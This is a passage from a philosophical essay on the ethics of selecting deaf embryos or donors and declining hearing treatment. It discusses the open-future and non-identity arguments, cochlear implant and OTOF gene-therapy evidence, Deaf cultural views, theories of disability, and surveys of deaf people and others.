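Schroeder allows that deafness may still restrict a child's options too much. His point is that nobody has explained why it does.

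Levy's example of a bicultural child avoids part of this difficulty, because two sets of options are easy to compare when one contains everything in the other and more. If a hearing child of deaf parents can do everything a deaf child could, and can also use spoken language with ease, the hearing child clearly has more options. Schroeder doubts that the hearing child would have all the deaf child's options, because a hearing child may find it hard in practice to become a full member of the Deaf community. This is a factual question, and hearing people with deaf parents are best placed to answer it. Even if Levy is right, a deaf child could have fewer options than a hearing child and still have enough.

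Tubig (2023), in *Is a deaf future an "Open" future?*, adds that the number of options open to a deaf person depends on the society around them. He argues that to condemn the selection of deaf embryos in general, critics would have to show that deafness restricts opportunity in every social context. He also thinks they neglect the relational side of autonomy, or how people need others to direct their own lives. For example, a deaf child whose family does not sign may have nobody to talk to about decisions that a deaf child in a signing family could discuss at home.

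This is a good reason not to treat deafness as a fixed loss of autonomy. But critics can still object that parents choose for a child who will live in a particular society, so a restriction that is likely in that society matters even if a better society could remove it. By the same reasoning, critics must also consider the particular family, and a signing household with deaf friends is one of the better places for a deaf child to grow up.

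Bělohrad (2023), in *Selecting for deafness*, grants that deaf people can have happy lives and that discrimination explains part of their disadvantage, but he still thinks it is wrong to select a deaf child. He argues that the choice makes the child needlessly dependent and makes the child's happiness conditional on staying within a fairly small community. He adds that deaf parents who reject the chance of a bicultural child do so for questionably self-regarding reasons.

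His worry about a small community is serious. If things go badly there, a deaf person has fewer places to go than a hearing person who signs. But the dependency is "needless" only from the parents' point of view, since this child could not have existed without it. The charge about motives avoids this problem, because parents can act selfishly without wronging anyone in particular. But it is hard to apply to Duchesneau and McCullough, who said they could guide a deaf child better, a reason that concerns the child as well as themselves.

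### Treating a child who already exists

Once a child has been born, a hearing aid, a cochlear implant or gene therapy does not change who the child is, so parents who decline treatment cannot defend their decision by appealing to the non-identity problem. If hearing would give the child more options, declining treatment takes those options from that same child. Feinberg's argument therefore applies straightforwardly to declining treatment, although it is difficult to apply to the choice of a donor.

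Schroeder notes that his argument extends to treatment, so parents may be entitled to refuse an implant for their child if deaf people have a good enough range of options. Critics object that the same reasoning would let parents cut a hearing child's auditory nerves. Schroeder replies that many people see a moral difference between doing something to a child and allowing a condition to continue. That difference, if real, would let him condemn the surgery and still permit the refusal. If it is not real, he thinks the common intuition is mistaken, rather than his argument.

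Duchesneau and McCullough proposed to wait until their son could decide for himself about a hearing aid. Children learn spoken language most easily when they are very young, so a hearing aid offered later may be worth less. Waiting may seem the natural way to respect an open future, but it settles something on the child's behalf, as does giving him the aid early.

Recent research on cochlear implants supports this concern. An implant bypasses damaged parts of the inner ear and stimulates the auditory nerve electrically. Falzone, Guerzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Early Cochlear Implant Promotes Global Development in Children with Severe-to-Profound Hearing Loss*, followed 24 children at two Italian hospitals. Doctors switched on the implants at a median age of 14 months (range 9 to 25). Before surgery, the quietest sounds the children could detect with hearing aids averaged 73.8 decibels.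 A year after activation, the average was 29.3 decibels, about as loud as a whisper.

The researchers also tested the children's development before surgery and a year after it, using age-adjusted scores. Language scores rose significantly and came close to normal, while scores in other areas, such as movement and coordination, stayed about the same. Children who got their implants earlier had better language and overall scores.

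The study was small and had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the implants. It is also weak evidence about families like the one in Maryland, because all the children had hearing parents and the researchers excluded anyone who had been exposed to sign language. For those children, the implant may have been the main route to any language. A deaf child of signing parents already has a language, so an implant would add a second. That option is still valuable, but losing it would do much less damage.

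The best age for a cochlear implant also depends on the cause of deafness. Kim and Choi's (2026) review, *Etiology-Driven Personalized Cochlear Implantation*, found that children with variants in GJB2, the gene for connexin 26, often do well with implants over a fairly wide range of ages. The range may be narrower for children with variants in another gene, OTOF.

### Gene therapy

Fahmy's reply rested on the explicit assumption that no gene therapy existed for the deaf child. That assumption no longer holds for every form of deafness. On April 23, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Otarmeni, a gene therapy for deafness caused by variants in the OTOF gene. People with two faulty copies of this gene do not make otoferlin, a protein that the inner ear needs to send sound signals to the brain. A surgeon infuses modified viruses into the cochlea to deliver a working copy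 of the gene.

The FDA relied on a trial of 24 patients aged 10 months to 16 years, all with severe-to-profound or profound hearing loss. Of the 20 whose results it could evaluate, 16 (80%) improved enough to detect sounds of 70 decibels or quieter after 24 weeks (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). That is a big change for someone who began above 90, but a child at 70 decibels would still miss ordinary conversation without a hearing aid. UW Otolaryngology's *FDA Approves First and Only Gene Therapy for Genetic Hearing Loss* reports that 42% reached normal hearing with longer follow-up. That percentage cannot refer to all 20 patients, since 42% of 20 is not a whole number, so it probably describes a smaller group.

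The trial had no control group either, but this matters less than in the implant study because this form of deafness does not get better by itself. The long-term effects are a larger uncertainty. The FDA granted accelerated approval, which it may withdraw unless further evidence shows that the improvement lasts and helps with speech and quality of life.

Few deaf children can benefit from OTOF gene therapy so far. OTOF variants cause between 2% and 8% of inherited deafness that occurs without other symptoms. Gallaudet University's *Human Diversity & Our Shared Future* puts the number of affected newborns in the United States at about 50 a year. The first American hospital to offer the approved treatment had given it to two children by late August 2026, according to WVBO-FM's *Children’s Wisconsin first in nation to provide gene therapy* (2026). The manufacturer, Regeneron, provides the drug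 free in the United States, though Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) noted that families may have to pay for the surgery. As of April, Regeneron was still planning its applications in other countries.

A treatment for GJB2 deafness would affect far more people. Variants in this gene cause about half of recessive deafness without other symptoms, according to The Hearing Review's *Sensorion Receives French Regulatory Approval to Initiate HearConnex Gene Therapy Trial* (2026). No approved treatment targets the underlying cause. Doctors treated the first child in a GJB2 trial in August 2026, and the French company Sensorion aims to treat the first patient in another by early 2027. Fahmy's assumption is now false for eligible children with OTOF deafness who can get the treatment, but it still holds for GJB2 deafness outside these early trials and for the many other forms with no approved gene therapy.

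Where a treatment exists, choosing a deaf donor or embryo closes off even less of the child's future, because the child may still be able to hear. The parents close off that option if they later refuse treatment. A couple who select a deaf embryo and also intend to refuse gene therapy can appeal to non-identity to defend the selection, but not the refusal.

Levy's point about two cultures is also stronger here than it was against choosing a deaf donor. A child who gets gene therapy can still learn to sign from deaf parents, and would then have both languages. This is a strong reason to treat a child with OTOF deafness who has healthy outer hair cells and is otherwise a good candidate. The surgical risks and the uncertainty about how long the benefit lasts count against treatment, and parents may reasonably weigh them differently while the evidence is so new.

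Treatment can also close options. Otarmeni, a gene therapy for OTOF deafness, is not suitable for an ear that already has a cochlear implant, so choosing an implant rules out the therapy in that ear. Parents can keep the choice open by getting a genetic diagnosis before surgery. The decision is harder for a child with GJB2 deafness, because waiting for a therapy that may never arrive could use up the years in which an implant helps most.

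Deaf organizations disagree about gene therapy for deafness. In *Standing Our Ground* (2026), the National Association of the Deaf firmly opposed using it to change whether people can hear. It also asked that families learn about Deaf life and sign language before they decide. Feinberg's principle supports this request better than it supports the opposition to treatment, since withholding the therapy from every deaf child would also make the decision for them. Gallaudet University says it respects each family's right to make an informed choice, and advises parents that early access to language matters most, whatever they decide about treatment.

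## Is deafness a disadvantage? Deaf testimony, surveys and theories of disability

Many Deaf people do not see deafness as simply a medical problem, which makes opposition to treating it easier to understand. *Deaf Community and Genetics* (Middleton, Emery and colleagues, 2013) contrasts the medical model, which treats deafness as a pathology to correct, with a cultural model. The cultural model treats Deaf people as a community with its own language and history, whose members need not think anything is wrong with them.

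On the cultural model, a Deaf person at a bank is much like a Spanish speaker at a bank where the staff speak only English. Both could do their business easily if the staff knew their language. The comparison is not exact, because the Spanish speaker can learn English by listening to it and a profoundly deaf person cannot.

Some Deaf people reject the word "disabled". The philosopher Wallis (2019), in *Is it ever morally permissible to select for deafness in one's child?*, cites two scholars who note that the American Sign Language sign for disability does not cover being deaf. But Wallis also quotes Rebecca Atkinson, a partially deaf writer, who warns that "I'm not disabled, I'm Deaf" can imply that disability is shameful. I. King Jordan, the first deaf president of Gallaudet, reported that Deaf couples who do not mind whether their child is deaf often still hope to avoid other conditions,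 such as motor impairments. So the Deaf-culture view may be a claim about deafness rather than disability in general.

About 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, so most Deaf people find the community outside their own family. In *Deaf by design*, Gary Kerridge, an Australian disability officer who lost his hearing as a young child, says that many of them feel accepted for the first time when they find it, after years of isolation. He also says that Deaf people always regard hearing people from Deaf families as somewhat culturally distinct, even those who sign well. If he is right, a hearing child of deaf parents may not belong to both cultures as fully as Levy supposed.

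Many people with hearing loss do not share the cultural view, especially those who lost their hearing later in life. Others combine parts of both models. Fitzgerald, Bathard and colleagues (2013), in *Reproduction, Ethics and Heritable Deafness*, interviewed three New Zealand families who insisted that deafness was an inconvenience, not a disability, and blamed hearing society for most of the difficulties. Yet all the deaf members of one family had chosen cochlear implants once they could no longer manage with the hearing they had. A daughter in that family remembered a bully's insults from primary school, and a girl in another was the only deaf pupil in a school of 750.

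### The comparison with race and sex

Duchesneau and McCullough compared themselves to parents who want a girl, and one of them added that black people have harder lives too. Anstey, in *Are attempts to have impaired children justifiable?* (2002), sets out the argument behind this comparison. The argument is that it is not wrong to try to have a child who will suffer harms that society imposes. Deaf people, women and people of color all suffer such harms, so we should judge trying to have a deaf child no differently from trying to have a girl or a black child.

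The first premise is plausible. Few people think that black parents do wrong by having black children in a racist society, because the fault lies with the racists. However, the argument works only if society imposes all the important disadvantages of deafness. In a perfectly just society, being black would be no disadvantage, but a deaf person would still be unable to hear a voice from the next room.

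Sex is also a poor example, because many people who see nothing wrong with wanting a girl object to selecting one. A closer parallel is a black couple who ask a sperm bank for a black donor. They too want a child who will belong to their community, and few people would criticize them.

Anstey accepts that the couple's decision was reasonable but argues that the law should not let anyone select for or against deafness. Steve Emery took a similar position at the Cardiff debate. Banning both would avoid ranking hearing lives above deaf ones. It would also stop hearing couples from using embryo selection to avoid deafness, a far more common request than selecting for it.

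### Can a trait have costs and still be neutral?

The New Zealand families described real hardships and still denied that deafness was a disability. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's mere-difference view makes sense of this combination. On this view, a disability makes someone's body unusual but does not by itself make that person worse off. Barnes calls a trait "locally bad" for someone if it lowers their well-being in some respect or at some time, and "globally bad" if it lowers their well-being overall. Being unable to follow a public meeting that has no interpreter is locally bad, but this does not show that deafness is globally bad, because deafness may bring benefits elsewhere.

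Wallis lists some possible benefits of deafness. Signers from different countries can learn to understand one another much faster than speakers of unrelated languages. Kitty O'Neil, a deaf stuntwoman who set the women's land-speed record in 1976, said that deafness helped her concentrate. The philosopher Rachel Cooper examined such benefits in detail and concluded only that deafness is probably bad for some deaf people and not for others.

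Barnes's main evidence is the testimony of disabled people, who mostly do not think their lives are worse overall. She adds that majorities have a poor record of judging what life is like for minorities. A common reply is that people adapt to a loss and may report being content with a life that has become worse. This reply is weaker when applied to the testimony of people born deaf, since they never lost their hearing. And if adapting makes people happier, their lives may really be going better.

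Cooper points out that nobody has lived one whole life deaf and another hearing, so nobody can compare the two from experience. This limits hearing people's knowledge as much as deaf people's. The deaf people who speak in public are also not a random sample. A Deaf professor with many signing friends is more likely to publish an essay than a deaf person who never learned to sign and has few friends. Their testimony is therefore strong evidence that a deaf life can go very well, but weaker evidence about how deafness affects people on average.

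Jeff McMahan objects that if deafness, blindness and the loss of both legs were each neutral, someone with all three should be no worse off than anyone else, which is very hard to believe. Barnes replies that each disability brings local harms, and enough disabilities together can make a life worse overall even if no single one does.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose deafness lowers someone's well-being by 6 points through missed sounds and conversations but raises it by 6 through sign language and the Deaf community. Blindness also lowers it by 6 and raises it by 6, partly through a richer experience of sound. Each is neutral by itself. But a person who is both deaf and blind cannot see signs or enjoy sounds, so most of the gains disappear while the losses remain, and the total could fall to nearly −12.

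This answers McMahan's argument, though it does not show that deafness by itself is neutral. It also points to one disadvantage of deafness, which is that a deaf person who goes blind loses the main way of following a conversation, while a hearing person who goes blind can still talk with people as before. Most deaf people never lose their sight, but some do, such as people with Usher syndrome, a genetic condition that affects both hearing and sight.

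### A definition based on well-being

Savulescu and Kahane (2011), in *Disability*, propose a "welfarist" account. They define a disability as a stable physical or psychological trait that significantly lowers a person's well-being in given circumstances, not counting the effects of prejudice against that person. The definition does not depend on what is normal. On this account, asthma is a mild disability for many people, and poor impulse control may be a more serious one than a missing arm.

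The same trait can be a disability for one person and not for another, depending on their circumstances. Savulescu and Kahane discuss the Maryland couple and suggest that deafness might be only a trivial disability for someone who lives entirely within a well-resourced deaf community. Hearing would count as a disability for some deaf adults, whose plans depend on being deaf and who would find it painful to become hearing.

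However, they think deafness is a disability in most present circumstances. It prevents people from enjoying goods that consist of sound, such as music, and makes many other things harder in a world that relies on speech. They deny that all of this is injustice, because a society may have good reasons to rely on speech, and it is odd to blame society when a deaf person doesn't hear an approaching tiger.

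Barnes and welfarists such as Savulescu and Kahane disagree less than their definitions suggest. Savulescu and Kahane define a disability as bad for the person who has it, so a trait that does no overall harm does not count as one, while Barnes holds that such a trait can still be a disability. Both sides accept that deafness has drawbacks and that its overall effect depends on the rest of a person's life. They differ mainly in what they expect that effect to be for a typical deaf person.

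Leaving prejudice out of the definition matters for the comparison with race. A child's expected well-being depends on everything that will happen to the child, including prejudice. If procreative beneficence counts prejudice, parents in a racist society would have a reason to avoid having a child whom racists will target. Most people would find that repugnant. Defenders of the principle can leave out prejudice, as the welfarist definition does, but then they must also leave out any part of a deaf child's disadvantage that comes from prejudice. This weakens the case against choosing deafness, though the examples of the music and the tiger still support it.

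### From neutral to permissible

Wallis uses Barnes's view to defend selecting a deaf embryo. Critics say the choice harms the child, restricts the child's plans or makes the world worse. Wallis replies that these objections all assume deafness is bad overall, which is what the critics need to prove. This is a fair reply to some of the objections, but someone can worry about a deaf child's options without believing that deaf people are less happy, as Schroeder's distinction between opportunity and well-being showed.

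Wallis concludes that selecting for deafness is sometimes permissible, and has in mind a child who signs from birth in a Deaf family and whose society accommodates deaf people. Few deaf children can expect all of this. Duchesneau and McCullough could raise a child with sign language in a Deaf family, but they could not ensure that society would accommodate the child.

The argument also makes it harder to explain why deafening a hearing child is wrong. Barnes holds that causing someone serious harm is wrong even if other benefits will probably outweigh it, so she can condemn causing some disabilities while calling them neutral overall. Wallis defends selection partly by saying that deafness does not involve such serious harm. But then Barnes's principle no longer explains why parents may not deafen a baby, and Wallis would need another reason, such as the wrong of interfering with a healthy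 child's body.

Writing in 2005 about the ethics of reproducing deafness, Trevor Johnston accepts that deaf people have good and meaningful lives but argues that some of their limits are biological. Ending discrimination would not let a deaf person hear birdsong. Barnes can accept this point by calling the limit a local bad, but it refutes the stronger claim that deafness is a disadvantage only because of how hearing people behave. The couple's comparison with race depends on that claim.

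Robert Sparrow's 2002 paper *Better off Deaf* defends the couple differently. He argues that deaf parents may be much better parents to a deaf child, because that child will belong wholeheartedly to their culture. They need not believe that Deaf life is better in general. Wallis adds that a hearing child of deaf parents will make hearing friends who do not sign, and the parents may struggle to talk to those friends or to help their child with experiences they have never had.

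Sparrow's argument fits what Duchesneau and McCullough said. But parents do most of the work of raising a child in the first two decades, and the child may be deaf for eighty years. A closer bond in childhood would have to bring large or lasting benefits to outweigh even a modest disadvantage in later decades. Some deaf parents also manage well with hearing children. Ted Supalla, a deaf linguist, signs with his hearing children, who speak to his hearing wife.

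### What deaf people think about genetic testing

Anna Middleton, a British genetic counselor, led two of the best-known surveys. The first, *Attitudes of Deaf Adults toward Genetic Testing for Hereditary Deafness* (Middleton, Hewison and Mueller 1998), used a questionnaire placed on every seat at the "Deaf Nation" conference, which 87 deaf delegates answered. Of these, 55% thought genetic testing would do more harm than good, and 46% thought its use devalued deaf people. Thirteen delegates (15%) said they would prefer to have deaf children. Fourteen would consider a prenatal test for deafness, including four of those who preferred deaf children.

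A conference on Deaf culture attracts people who care strongly about it, and a speaker had just urged the audience to educate hearing people. Middleton and colleagues acknowledged that the setting may have made delegates more openly negative, so the 15% figure is probably too high for deaf people as a whole.

The second survey, Middleton, Hewison and Mueller's *Prenatal Diagnosis for Inherited Deafness* (2001), was much larger. It collected 1,314 questionnaires from across Britain, and only about a third of the deaf participants were culturally Deaf. The table gives numbers of people.

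| Group | Participants | Would consider a prenatal test | Might abort a deaf fetus | Might abort a hearing fetus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf | 644 | 132 | 8 | 3 |
| Hard of hearing or deafened | 143 | 56 | 6 | 0 |
| Hearing, with a deaf parent or child | 527 | 258 | 41 | 0 |

According to the paper's abstract, 6% of deaf participants would consider aborting a deaf fetus and 2% a hearing one, but these are percentages of the 132 people who would consider a test. As shares of all 644 deaf participants, they are about 1.2% and 0.5%. Deaf people in this survey were more likely to consider abortion to avoid having a deaf child than a hearing one, although very few would consider either.

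Among the 132, more than half did not mind whether their child could hear, 48 preferred a hearing child and 11 preferred a deaf one. Nine of those 11 were culturally Deaf. In every group, most people who wanted a test wanted it to prepare for the child.

These numbers have limits too. Most of the answers came from questionnaires in magazines for deaf readers, and only 14% of those were returned. Carol Padden, a deaf linguist, says in *Deaf by design* that deaf people know it is risky to admit in public to wanting a test in order to have a deaf child, and some may have been cautious even in a questionnaire. Above all, the survey question was about abortion, a far more drastic step than choosing a donor. Middleton and her colleagues thought couples might be more willing to select an embryo than to end a pregnancy. So the 0.5% does not measure how many deaf people would do what Duchesneau and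 McCullough did.

Stern and colleagues published another survey of deaf and hard of hearing people in 2002. According to Middleton and colleagues' 2013 review, it also found that Deaf participants expected genetic testing to do more harm than good, and that a small number would consider ending a pregnancy if the fetus could hear. Other studies found more favorable attitudes. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe one by Boudreault and colleagues (2010) of 256 deaf adults in California, who were keen to learn why they were deaf but had little interest in using tests to choose a partner or decide whether to have children. These results need not conflict, because a person can want an explanation for being deaf without wanting to prevent deafness.

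### Hearing children, hearing parents and doctors

A hearing child born to the Maryland couple would have been a CODA, a hearing person with deaf parents. In 2009 the Australian researchers Mand and colleagues reported on an anonymous online survey of 66 CODAs. Of these, 72.3% had no preference between deaf and hearing children, and 45.5% considered deafness a distinct culture rather than a disability. Most (60%) thought that reproductive technology should not be available for selecting either for or against deafness. Cook's *Imagining designer deaf babies* puts the opposition at 77%, but the abstract of Mand and colleagues' paper gives 60%.

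The CODAs' objection to selection in both directions resembles Anstey's. It gives no special support to a law like Britain's, which restricts selection in only one direction. Their views on culture are less one-sided than they may seem, since 45.5% is a minority. The sample was small, and CODAs who feel close to the Deaf community may have been more likely to answer. CODAs know what it is like to grow up hearing with deaf parents, but they have not lived as deaf people.

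Hearing parents of deaf children usually have no previous experience of deafness. Elander, Värendh and colleagues (2026), in *Parental experience of whole genome sequencing for children with sensorineural hearing loss*, interviewed ten Swedish parents of nine children under five, six of whom had profound hearing loss. The parents wanted to know what had caused the hearing loss and what to expect. One mother learned at what she thought was a routine appointment that her child had Usher syndrome, which she called "horrible." Another parent pointed out that a genetic result shows that a boy is deaf, but not that he has two working implants and can sign.

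These interviews show why parents value a diagnosis and that it can affect their plans for more children. They do not show how common any view is. The researchers approached the families of 20 children, but the parents of 11 did not take part. Participants also had to speak Swedish, which would exclude parents who only sign.

Health professionals are more favorable to testing than the deaf people in Middleton's surveys. In *Views of healthcare professionals on the inclusion of genes* (2023), a survey about screening couples for recessive variants, 55% of respondents wanted the screening to include deafness, 32% were unsure and 12% were opposed. 86% thought couples should be able to choose whether to learn their chances of having a deaf child, but this group could include people who would never advise anyone to avoid having one.

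### Do other people notice the non-identity problem?

Philosophers often appeal to what "most people" think about cases like Dom and Hannah, but they have rarely surveyed the public. An online survey in *Zika, contraception and the non-identity problem* (2017) included several such cases. One was Parfit's example of a 14-year-old girl who has a child now instead of waiting and having a different child with a better start in life. In the Zika case, participants chose between mosquito control, which protects children who would exist anyway, and contraception, which changes which children are born.

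One weakness of the design was that someone might prefer mosquito control because it prevents other diseases or because they dislike contraception, rather than because it helps particular children. The same researchers therefore ran a larger online survey, *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* (2019), to find out whether non-identity itself influenced people's choices. Its participants were educated volunteers, so it is a better test of how such people reason than of what the public believes.

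The researchers' philosophical reason for asking came from John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and our judgments about cases until they fit together. When the public's judgments differ sharply from a philosopher's conclusion, that is a reason to recheck the argument. If most people saw no moral difference between making a hearing embryo deaf and selecting a deaf one, McMahan and Savulescu could no longer say that their Two-Tier View matches common opinion, but they could still argue that common opinion is mistaken.
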